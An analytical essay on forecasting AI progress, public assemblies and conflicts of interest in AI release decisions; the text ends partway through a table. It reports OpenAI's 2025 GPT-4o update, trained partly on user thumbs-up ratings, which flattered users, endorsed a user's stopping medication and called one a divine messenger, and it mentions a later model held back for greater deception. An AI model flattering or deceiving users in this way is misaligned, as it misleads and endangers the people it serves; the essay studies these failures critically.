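The American psychologist Philip Tetlock spent two decades measuring how often experts are right. According to *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026), he became curious in the 1980s because highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going.

Tetlock collected more than 80,000 predictions from 284 people who commented or gave advice on politics and economics for a living. He typically described three possible futures, such as a country's economy growing faster, more slowly or at the same rate as before, and asked for the probability of each. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that on average the experts did about as well as someone who gave all three futures the same probability. Simple statistical rules that extended recent trends did better. Specialists were hardly more accurate within their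 own field than outside it, though in both cases they easily beat undergraduates who had read a short briefing.

So knowledge helped, but only up to a level that a well-read outsider could reach. This weakens the claim that only specialists can foresee the effects of a release, but it also gives little support for relying on a snap poll of the public, since the undergraduates came last.

Tetlock and his colleagues later found that some people forecast world events well year after year. Most of these "superforecasters" qualified by finishing in the top 2% of a tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. They are generalists, so comparing them with AI specialists helps show how useful specialist knowledge is for forecasting.

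### How well specialists have predicted AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that Tetlock helped to found, brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics. They answered 172 questions and tried to persuade one another. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions whose answers are now known. Four of these concerned AI benchmarks, and the table gives the probability that each group had assigned to the actual outcome of each.

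| What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The AI experts were less surprised than the superforecasters, but AI progress surprised both groups. The experts' advantage also may not have come from understanding AI. On clean energy, experts again expected faster progress than superforecasters did, but their forecasts were less accurate. The experts' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $3.50 per kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, while the actual cost was $7.50. Perhaps experts tend to be optimistic about progress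 in fields like their own, and in AI the more optimistic forecasts happened to be more accurate.

Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants. This is the best evidence here against asking untrained people to forecast alone. But neither experts nor superforecasters, taken individually, beat a rule that assumed nothing would change or one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts greatly improved accuracy, as Condorcet would have expected.

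The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, surveys experts about AI roughly every month. Its 339 members include highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at frontier AI companies (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote explanations for their forecasts. They expected faster progress than the public on most questions. For example, the median expert thought AI would score 75% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by 2030, while the median member of the public thought it would score 50%.

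Experts also disagreed with each other a lot. About half of the variation in their forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

Some advances have already come sooner than the panel expected. In the summer of 2025 the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) records that the experts gave this a 10% chance by 2027 and 20% by 2030, and that superforecasters and the public mostly gave similar figures. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, while working with Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026)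 reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and that independent mathematicians used several proof-checkers to confirm that every step was valid. OpenAI had already released a solution to another of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September.

About one in ten of the events that a good forecaster rates at 10% should happen, so this alone doesn't prove the panel was wrong. Some members also gave low figures because the prize's rules require a wait of at least two years after publication, whatever AI can do. But the panel's forecasts were also too low on other questions. In spring 2026 it forecast how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, with length measured by the time a human expert would need. The median expert's answer was 3.4 hours and the public's was 3 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts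 and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

Forecasters have sometimes done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast was about right on two AI benchmarks and fairly close on two more, but underestimated progress on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, by 20 percentage points. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at a survey of 352 AI researchers from about six years earlier and judged their predictions on 32 milestones roughly right overall. The cybersecurity error is still worrying, because a company that relies on such forecasts to plan a release may not have strong protections ready if a model is better at hacking than expected.

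### Knowing the model and knowing what people will do with it

Testing a model and predicting its effects on society are different skills. Someone who looks for flaws in a browser finds out within hours whether an attack works, and can learn from thousands of attempts. A prediction about how a chatbot will affect teenagers' friendships may take ten years to check, and even then it may be unclear how much of the change the chatbot caused. Psychologists generally expect expertise to develop where feedback is quick and clear, so testers are probably better at testing models than at predicting their social effects.

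The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel provides some evidence that technical knowledge makes little difference to the broader forecasts. Murphy and colleagues compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, and found small differences that were rarely statistically significant. If knowing how models work gave people much better foresight, one might expect the computer scientists' predictions to differ clearly from those of the other groups.

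Experts and the public sometimes agree about AI's social effects. In the spring 2026 survey, 68.4% of experts and 66.7% of the public expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. They disagreed about difficult decisions: 58.3% of experts but only 36.9% of the public thought AI would make people better at making them. The question covers the next 20 years, so nobody knows yet who is right.

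Experts disagree most about the largest dangers. In one project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk from AI. The worried participants, all domain experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The results of a tournament the institute ran don't provide a good way to choose between such groups, because participants' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks. Whoever picked the members of a panel on catastrophic risk would therefore strongly influence its conclusion.

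The decision-maker also has to predict how much difference a release would make, such as how many more hospitals attackers will break into next year if the company releases the model now, with these safeguards, than if it waits a month. Since the company can only do one or the other, nobody can simply look up the difference afterwards, and forecasters can be wrong about releases for years without finding out.

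Better forecasting tools don't yet solve the problem of foreseeing a release's effects. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), researchers who examined about a million questions on four forecasting platforms found that crowds' probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but were biased in some highly consequential areas. AI systems now forecast well too. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems, but by a margin too small to be statistically significant. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, thinks AI forecasters already equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions. But among the remaining challenges he lists questions of the form "if this happens, how will it affect that?", which are the kind that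 release decisions depend on.

A developer can learn more by releasing a model in stages. For example, it can give the model to a random half of the customers who want it and compare them with the other half. This works for effects on the customers themselves, such as loneliness or lost working time, but much less well for attacks, because a single attacker with access can harm people who have never used the model.

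### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and had to decide whether to trust its testers' impressions or its users' ratings. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. One of them used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give ChatGPT's replies as an extra reward in training, so the model learned to give replies users would like.

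OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes four kinds of check that the company carried out before launching updates:

- Automated tests measured mathematics, coding, conversation and personality.
- Experienced model designers talked with the model at length to get a feel for its behaviour, which staff called "vibe checks".
- Safety tests looked mainly for help that a malicious user could get, and also examined replies about subjects such as suicide and health. A bad result here could block a launch.
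- In a trial known as an A/B test, a small number of users got the new version, and the company looked at their ratings, their preferences between replies and how they used it.

The automated tests mostly looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the update. A few expert testers worried about the model's changed tone and style, and some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of them specifically reported sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with its user. OpenAI's staff had been discussing that risk for some time, and its published rules prohibited sycophancy in its models, but no test required for launch measured it. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

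The update reached users on 24 and 25 April. The updated model flattered people, but it also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collected users' reports that ChatGPT had praised a joke proposal to sell excrement on a stick, supported a user's decision to stop taking medication, and told another user after an hour's conversation that he was a divine messenger. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about a day.

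In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) suggests two reasons why OpenAI relied on the ratings. He estimates that the company had something like hundreds of signals to check, and nearly all of them looked good. He also argues that AI researchers make their living by improving measurable scores, so they find it natural to trust a measurement over a hunch. He thinks the launch was an honest mistake, and rejects the theory that OpenAI made the model flattering on purpose and retreated only because people complained.

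The measurements were also less independent than they looked. OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn a thumbs-up, and then judged it partly by how often it earned one. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well on such a test. The training method and the test shared a blind spot, as the fifteen experts did in the jury theorem example.

OpenAI then promised to treat behavioural problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the user trials looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even minor updates along with their known limitations. Georgetown Law observed in July 2025 that the company had published only general summaries of its fixes, and that who had authorised the launch was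 still an open question. The new launch rule is at least consistent with OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it was more deceptive than its predecessor.

### What the testers got right

The testers' impressions turned out to be a better guide than the ratings, and OpenAI would have done well to investigate them. But this doesn't show that the public was wrong about the release, because a user who clicks thumbs-up is only saying that she liked one reply. Nobody told the users in the trial that the model might encourage a person with delusions, or asked them whether OpenAI should launch it anyway. People who had heard about that danger and discussed it might well have voted no. Lambert cites a remark by the AI researcher John Schulman that sycophancy probably arises when the person who writes a prompt also rates the reply, and a citizen judging other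 people's conversations would not be in that position.

The people who overruled the testers also worked for OpenAI, and many of them presumably had technical knowledge too. They preferred to rely on numbers, so the episode is better described as a disagreement within the company about which evidence to trust.

The testers noticed that something was odd, but they did not predict that the model would support people who stopped taking their medication. Lambert points out that AI models often seem odd, and that it can be very hard to say why. Suppose that 5 of every 100 updates are harmful, and that testers have a bad feeling about all 5 but also about 19 of the harmless ones. Only about one in five of their warnings would be justified, and a company that cancelled every update they warned about would lose 19 good updates to avoid 5 bad ones. A better response would be to delay the update for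 a week or two and find out what was bothering the testers.

Ordinary users also helped to expose the fault. OpenAI spent the weekend after the launch monitoring user feedback and internal signals, while people published conversations that none of its tests had covered. Lambert suggests that staff might miss such faults because many people at leading AI companies use special prompts or versions of the models, so they don't see what an average customer sees. However, these users could report the harm only because they had already been exposed to it.

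### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

A few months later OpenAI misjudged its users again. On 7 August 2025 it launched GPT-5, a stronger model, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested. Some had built their work around the older model and found their usual prompts no longer gave the results they wanted, while others said they had lost a friend. Within about a day Sam Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying customers and admitted the company had underestimated how much some of GPT-4o's qualities mattered to people.

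OpenAI's engineers could measure how much better GPT-5 was at mathematics and coding, but those scores couldn't show how many people would miss GPT-4o, or why. The users were the experts on that, much as the wearer of a shoe, in Dewey's example, knows best where it pinches. OpenAI had less excuse for being surprised than it had in April, because it had since acknowledged that many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

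However, the protest doesn't prove that bringing GPT-4o back was the right decision. People who are content with a change seldom complain about it, so the protesters were probably not typical. Some may also have been attached to the flattery that made the model risky, which the April rollback had reduced but not necessarily eliminated. Users' statements that they depend on a chatbot are good evidence that they do, but don't show that the dependence is good for them. Later that August, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged him.

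OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. This time it gave two weeks' notice, and explained that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure probably understates how many people wanted it, because only paying customers could choose it. ChatGPT also has so many users that 0.1% of them is still a lot of people, and some of those people cared far more about the decision than other users did.

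OpenAI knew from the percentage how many people would be affected, but not what they would lose or whether some would be better off. The company had given the April update to a small group of users. It could similarly have found out more before the first withdrawal by taking GPT-4o away from a small group of volunteers and asking them a month later how they were getting on.

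## What lay participants have contributed when asked

OpenAI's users could describe what they lost when GPT-4o disappeared, but nobody gave them evidence to weigh or asked them for a recommendation. In 1976, Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked a group of its residents to weigh evidence and make a recommendation about recombinant DNA, a new technique for joining genes from different organisms. Some biologists feared that it could turn harmless bacteria into dangerous ones.

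### The scientists' meeting at Asilomar

Biologists had first tried to settle the matter themselves. In 1974 a group of American scientists called for a voluntary pause in some experiments, and in February 1975 researchers from many countries met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide whether to end the pause. They concluded that most of the work could go ahead if laboratories matched their precautions to the danger. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into guidelines in June 1976.

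Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, explain that the scientists at Asilomar kept to questions of safety and deliberately left out ethical and legal ones, partly for lack of time and partly because the applications still seemed speculative. Paul Berg, one of the organisers, adds in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (2004) that the participants had a stake in letting the science continue and in not leaving other people to write the rules.

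He thinks the meeting won the public's trust because the scientists raised the alarm about their own work and let reporters watch them argue. But he doubts the same approach would work in disputes where people have money at stake, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants AI companies to copy it.

### The Cambridge review board

Harvard wanted to build a laboratory at P3, the second-highest of the four levels of physical containment. According to *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025), Harvard's newspaper notice of a public meeting about the building work didn't mention recombinant DNA. After a local paper reported the plan in June 1976, Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had quarrelled with Harvard for years, called public hearings. The city council then voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the more dangerous experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*,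 and later extended it by another three months. It also asked for a citizens' board to study the risk.

The City of Cambridge (1976) let its manager, James Sullivan, choose the members, and he explained his reasoning in a letter to the council. He had rejected a panel of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He had also rejected a panel of scientists, because scientists disagreed about the danger and he thought it would be extremely hard to find a knowledgeable one who hadn't already taken a view.

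Sullivan chose nine residents, including a former mayor, a structural engineer, a public health nurse and a nun who worked for a local hospital. None had done biological research (Cambridge Day, 2026), but two were physicians, one of them a specialist in infectious diseases. Another member, Sheldon Krimsky, was an academic sympathetic to Science for the People, a left-wing scientists' group that had campaigned against leaving the decision to researchers. So the board was better informed than a random sample of residents would have been, and less neutral than Sullivan's letter suggests.

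The members worked like a jury. According to *A Controversy On Tape*, they cross-examined experts on both sides and could hire consultants and request laboratory plans. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that they heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, then deliberated for 25 hours. Scheffler reports that they required proof "beyond all reasonable doubt" that the research was safe for the city, which put the burden of proof on the universities.

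In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended allowing P3 research, under the NIH guidelines and some further conditions. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) contains most of those conditions. At the P3 level, scientists had to use host organisms that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. They also had to test the organisms they made for antibiotic resistance and try to detect whether any were living in laboratory workers' intestines. Each institution's safety committee had to include technicians and at least one outsider from the community. The city banned research more hazardous than P3 and could close a laboratory that broke the rules.

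Mayor Vellucci proposed a complete ban instead. Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that the proposal failed and that Vellucci then joined the rest of the council in adopting the board's recommendations.

### How well the board did

Dalton's *DNA, Eventually* quoted praise from both George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, who supported it. Meselson's one reservation was that a P3 laboratory combined with weakened bacteria would have been safe enough even for P4 experiments. But David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained that the city had forbidden work that the NIH allowed.

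Berg wrote in 2004 that scientists had since done hundreds of millions of such experiments without any documented harm to public health. The board was therefore right to let the research continue and probably stricter than it needed to be. The Asilomar scientists had reached much the same conclusion, so the residents showed no more foresight than the experts. Daniel Hayes, who chaired the board by the end, said the residents' extra precautions came from other groups' reports, and that the rule about weakened bacteria came from a University of Michigan study.

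The members contributed a judgement about which experts to believe and how much extra caution was worth the trouble. They were in a better position than the universities to make this judgement because, as they wrote in their report, they had never worried about whether the universities would lose grants or researchers, a concern they called the "empathy factor".

Including residents broadened the inquiry less than one might expect. The board treated the philosophical issues as outside its remit, much as the Asilomar scientists had. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked on recombinant DNA at the time, told The Harvard Crimson that people had thought almost entirely about accidents and ignored bioterrorism. A citizens' panel on an AI model could also overlook deliberate misuse if its organisers asked only whether the model might malfunction.

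Scheffler found that Cambridge accidentally repealed the rules in 1978, and that by 1979 its oversight committee had lost too many members to function. Biogen, a biotechnology company that wanted a laboratory in the city, then helped to revive and revise the rules. Its executives liked that Cambridge had already debated the issue. In neighbouring Somerville, which had no such rules, residents' opposition led another company, the Genetics Institute, to give up on a site in 1981.

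Scheffler argues that local rules helped the biotechnology industry by making public reactions more predictable. Biogen also wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, so the rules don't fully explain the industry's presence in Cambridge, but they clearly didn't drive it away. Cambridge Day reports that 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits there.

### Six levels of power

The Cambridge board could only advise. *Democratic AI is Possible* provides a scale for comparing the board's power with that of later AI exercises. The scale, called the Democracy Levels and inspired by the levels of automation in self-driving cars, describes how much of a decision an authority has handed to a democratic process. The right-hand column below applies it to the release of an AI model.

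| Level | What the democratic process does | What this would mean for a release |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The company decides alone |
| L1 | Informs the decision | An assembly gives advice, which the company interprets as it likes |
| L2 | Specifies a decision that takes effect by default | An assembly writes a release rule, which the company can change or veto only by a procedure fixed beforehand |
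| L3 | Makes a binding decision | The company must follow the assembly's rule if it is feasible |
| L4 | Makes binding decisions that start automatically | Any plan to release a powerful model triggers an assembly |
| L5 | Also governs the process itself | Democratic bodies decide when assemblies meet and how they work |

A higher level isn't always better. According to the paper, it also matters whether participants are representative and well informed, and giving more power to a poor process can commit everyone to a bad decision. Meta's Oversight Board, for example, rules on individual posts on the company's social networks. Its rulings reach L4 because they routinely bind Meta, but its members don't represent the public.

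On this scale the Cambridge board was only at L1, yet almost all of its advice became law. The levels measure formal power, and the board's influence came from its circumstances. The moratorium kept the universities from starting the disputed experiments while the board worked, and the council had the legal power to impose the result on them. The board was also advising elected officials, whom voters could remove.

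### What the AI exercises asked

Two people close to the company exercises have written about them. Landemore, who wrote *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, is a political theorist who advised OpenAI on its programme. Siu, who wrote *Let the Public Govern AI* (2025), helps to run the Stanford laboratory that organises Meta's forums. *Democratic AI is Possible* itself places the Meta and Anthropic exercises at L1, and the other placements in this table follow from its definitions.

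| Exercise | Who took part | Subject | Release or behaviour? | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Public Assembly on High Risk AI (2023) | 40 randomly selected US residents | Risks and responsibility in four uses of AI | Neither: uses of AI in general | L0 |
| Meta's Community Forums on generative AI (2023 and 2024) | Representative samples from several countries | How chatbots and agents should treat users | Behaviour | L1 |
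| Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI (2023) | About 1,000 Americans, roughly representative | Principles for a chatbot | Behaviour | L1 |
| OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI (2023) | 10 teams from nearly 1,000 applicants | Methods for consulting the public | Mainly behaviour | L1 |
| Collective Intelligence Project with OpenAI (2023) | 1,000 people, demographically representative | Which risks from AI matter most | Neither: risks in general | L1 |
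| Stanford's Industry-Wide Forum (announced for autumn 2025) | Members of the public, for companies including Meta and Microsoft | What people want from AI agents | Behaviour | L1 |

The US Public Assembly gave its members the most time. They met by video over eight days, heard from eight computer scientists and ethicists, and discussed AI in health care, face recognition, internet search and public administration. George Washington University's *Public Opinion on AI* notes that the organisers paid the members.

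In *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI*, Zhang (2024) reports that more assembly members blamed harm on developers and on organisations that use AI than on individual users. Most wanted government agencies and courts, not developers, to decide who was accountable. They also agreed that violating people's rights is a serious harm even if the system is "technically correct", a judgement about what counts as failure that testers might not make. But university researchers and a non-profit ran the assembly, so it had no decision-maker to advise, and Zhang could only urge government agencies to hold their own assemblies.

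Meta gave participants briefing materials, put them in small groups and let them question experts. Siu counts 1,500 people from six countries across the two AI forums, while Landemore counts more than 1,000 at each. Participants discussed questions such as how long a chatbot should keep their data, and accepted many uses of chatbots as long as companies kept them properly informed. An earlier Meta forum, on bullying in virtual reality, involved nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries, so the method can work on a large scale.

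Anthropic's exercise had the most traceable effect on a model. The company removed duplicates from the public's principles, reworded some of them and trained a research model on the result. In some areas that model was less biased than one trained on Anthropic's own principles. The company also used one of the public's principles in training a model for customers. But in January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, written by a small internal team with help from the model and a few outside experts. Landemore objects that the public had no part in it. In 2025 the company also used an AI interviewer to survey nearly 81,000 users about their hopes for AI, but they answered separately and did not deliberate together as members of an assembly would.

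OpenAI's grants paid for prototypes. In OpenAI's separate exercise with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, participants discussed the risks of AI, which at least bear on release. OpenAI agreed only to take part in a roundtable and to consider and respond to the results, according to the project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization Alignment Assembly Report*. The project's *Alignment Assemblies* lists how and when to release models among the decisions that too few people make.

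Some campaigners want to go much further, though their plans are still proposals. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes an assembly that represents humanity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. If it could set the pace of frontier development, it would have far more influence over releases than any of these exercises. Connected by Data's *A Citizens' Track on AI Governance* promotes a network of community and global assemblies that would feed into international negotiations.

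### Are company exercises market research?

The Odyssean Institute, which promotes its own method of public deliberation, argues that efforts like these are superficial. OpenAI's participants only gave advice, and the company went on making its release decisions separately. The institute also objects that OpenAI asked how AI could improve democracy rather than how to develop AI democratically, so participants had to take the existence of its products for granted. It concludes that the programme looked a lot like market research.

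Siu's description of the Stanford forum gives some support to the institute's view. She says the forum will show companies what users want from AI agents and help them build users' trust, which are also goals of marketing. Market research can improve products, and someone who wants a chatbot to delete her data benefits if the company listens. But such research leaves out people who will never use the product, such as a patient whose hospital an attacker breaks into.

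The institute's complaint about competence is weaker. It quotes some of the principles that Anthropic's participants produced, such as "AI should be more convenient", as evidence that the organisers hadn't given them enough background. That principle is too vague to use, but another it quotes, that AI should say when it doesn't know something, is sensible, and developers are still struggling to achieve it.

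*Democratic AI is Possible*, two of whose authors worked at Meta, replies that these early exercises build the knowledge and capacity that more powerful ones would need. Organisers have to learn how to recruit representative groups, brief them fairly and get recommendations that a company can carry out, and taking on too much at once can backfire. The paper also shows that the next step could be small. Anthropic's exercise would have reached L2 if the company had fixed in advance how it would edit the public's principles and on what grounds it could reject them. A binding promise to adopt them would have raised it to L3.

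This is a good defence of a first attempt, but it gets weaker with each advisory exercise that leads only to another. Anthropic ran its exercise in 2023 and then wrote the 2026 constitution internally, a step back to L0 for that document. Companies could easily answer the criticism by trying L2 on a modest question, such as how much notice to give before withdrawing a model that people depend on.

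### What the record shows about lay competence

*From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) summarises encouraging studies of assemblies outside AI, which found that randomly selected groups deliberate well, can overcome polarisation, and are hard for elites to manipulate through framing. By the end of the US Public Assembly, nearly all its members felt able to explain what AI is and does, although people often overestimate their understanding. The Cambridge board is better evidence, because its members had to reach a verdict on a question that divided Nobel laureates, and scientists on both sides respected how they did it.

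Assemblies are less representative than they look, because most people decline the invitation. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) puts the usual acceptance rate at about 8 to 13%. Organisers can correct for age, sex and region, but not easily for attitudes. Suppose half the population distrusts AI companies, and 12% of those people accept an invitation, compared with 8% of everyone else. Then 60% of the assembly would distrust AI companies, even if its members matched the census exactly on age, sex and region. The same paper warns that people who spend months together may agree out of conformity as well as conviction.

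The Cambridge case also does not show whether the board's members would have recognised a real danger, because recombinant DNA research turned out to be safe. A board that approved everything would have been right as well, although this one added conditions and wanted the most hazardous experiments kept out of the city. The members also spent about 100 hours on a single set of rules, far more than an assembly could spend on every new model.

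No assembly has controlled the release of an AI model, so nobody knows how one would cope with secret evidence or with a company that stood to lose billions. Harvard and MIT scientists campaigned for their research in 1976 with street stalls and laboratory tours, but a frontier AI developer could spend far more on persuading an assembly of a hundred people.

A regulator could find out more by running an assembly alongside some real releases. Its members would see a summary of the test results, hear from specialists who disagreed with each other, and publish a recommendation before the company decided whether to release the model. After a few years, researchers could check whether the models the members had wanted to stop did more harm than the others. They would learn less about the models the company also held back, and nothing about how the members would behave if their decision were binding.

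## How working for the developer affects an expert's judgement

Most of the test results that such an assembly read would come from people the developer pays, as would much of the evidence given to a regulator. These experts usually know the system better than anyone else, and most are presumably honest. But working for the developer can change what an expert concludes and how much of that conclusion outsiders hear.

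An experiment about a lawsuit shows how someone can become biased without lying. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, gave pairs of students the file of a case in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and each could earn a bonus by correctly predicting what a judge would award. When the students learned their roles before reading the file, the motorcyclists' predictions averaged about $18,600 more than the drivers'. When they learned their roles after reading it, the gap was about $6,900. All of them read the same pages and had a reason to be accurate, so much of the bias probably arose while they were reading. An expert employed by the developer is always in the position of the first group, because she knows which side she is on before she sees the test results.

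### Pay, careers and colleagues

Employees of AI companies often own shares in them. If cancelling a launch lowers the company's value by 5%, an engineer with $2 million of shares loses $100,000, and she gets nothing for any attack the cancellation prevents. Her shares also give her a reason to prevent disasters, since a disaster could make them worthless. But that reason applies only if somebody traces the harm back to the company, so her shares give her little reason to prevent an attack that harms a hospital patient if nobody can identify the attacker.

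An expert who works for the developer also has a career incentive to approve a release. There are only about five frontier developers, so a safety specialist who becomes known for blocking launches may have few other places to work. Approving a dangerous model could ruin her reputation too, but only if the danger comes to light, whereas her manager will notice a blocked launch that same week.

A company can also end up with staff who favour its plans without putting pressure on anyone. People who think nobody should build frontier AI seldom apply for jobs building it, and employees who come to think so tend to leave. Suppose half of a company's 100 safety staff are worried about its plans and nobody changes their mind, but each year 20% of the worried staff leave, compared with 10% of the others. After five years, about 16 of the worried staff and 30 of the others remain, so the worried share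 has fallen from a half to just over a third.

Loyalty to colleagues can also affect an expert's judgement. The residents on the Cambridge review board thought they had an advantage because they had never worried about the universities losing grants. A tester who eats lunch with the people who spent a year building a model doesn't have that advantage. She may also be loyal to the company's mission. If she believes her employer is more careful than its rivals, she can sincerely conclude that a slightly risky launch is safer for the world than letting a rival take the lead. She may be right, but the same reasoning would justify almost any launch.

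### How a warning can get lost inside a company

Confidentiality terms usually forbid employees from publishing what they find, so the company chooses which findings outsiders see. Even if every tester is unbiased, the public gets a biased sample of their work.

Managers can also overrule their experts or change the wording of their advice. In January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* the next morning because cold weather could stop the boosters' rubber seals from working. NASA officials objected. Thiokol's managers conferred, and one told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company changed its recommendation, and the shuttle broke apart after launch, killing its crew of seven. A presidential commission found that the NASA officials who made the final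 decision hadn't known that the engineers opposed the launch.

Thiokol's engineers had judged the danger well despite their employer's interests. Protecting an expert's judgement from bias is therefore not enough if someone else can rewrite it before it reaches the person who decides. When OpenAI launched its flattering GPT-4o update in 2025, its managers at least knew that some testers were uneasy, but its users did not.

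### How large the bias is in medicine

Nobody has measured how much employment biases AI experts, but medical researchers have studied a similar problem for decades. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017), a review for Cochrane, a network that summarises medical evidence, covered 75 papers that compared drug and device studies with different funders. Manufacturer-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 of the other studies were favourable on each measure, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would find that the product worked and 67 would reach a favourable conclusion.

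Sloppy methods don't seem to explain the gap. The sponsored studies scored about as well as the others on standard measures of quality, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. Researchers can still favour a product through choices these measures miss, such as comparing it with too low a dose of a rival drug. The reviewers also found that conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies than in others, so some of the bias apparently enters when people write up the results.

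In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, Heres and colleagues (2006) found that 90% of company-sponsored trials comparing newer antipsychotic drugs directly with one another favoured the sponsor's drug. This is probably partly because companies pay for trials of drugs that they have good reason to expect will work. But that can't be the whole explanation, because two competing drugs can't each be better than the other.

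FDA advisers are closer to the position of an expert who judges whether a product is safe to sell. Genevieve Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, analysed 15,739 votes that 1,379 committee members cast between 1997 and 2011. She compared members who had financial ties to the company whose drug was under review with members who had none.

| Member's ties | Odds of voting for the company, relative to members with no ties | Chance of a favourable vote if a member with no ties would have a 50% chance |
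|---|---|---|
| To the company and its competitors | 1.16 times (could easily be chance) | 54% |
| Only to the company | 1.49 times | 60% |
| Sat on advisory boards for that company only | 4.97 times | 83% |

Being tied to one company seems to matter much more than having ties to the industry. An employee has a closer tie to a single company than any of these advisers had, so her bias might be at least as large. But AI companies hire some staff specifically to find problems, and drug companies don't choose their advisory boards for that.

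Pham-Kanter's figures can't show whether the money changed advisers' views or the company picked advisers who already liked its products. The advice warrants equal scepticism in either case, but the cause matters when choosing a remedy, because banning advisers from owning shares wouldn't stop a company from hiring optimists.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to disclose it. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* by asking students to estimate how much money was in several jars of coins. The estimators saw each jar briefly from a distance. Other students, acting as advisers, could examine it closely and send the estimator a suggestion. The researchers paid every estimator for accuracy. They paid some advisers for the estimator's accuracy and others for getting the estimator to guess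 high. Only some estimators learned that their adviser earned more if they guessed high.

| What the adviser earned money for | Average suggestion | Estimator's average guess |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | $16.48 | $14.21 |
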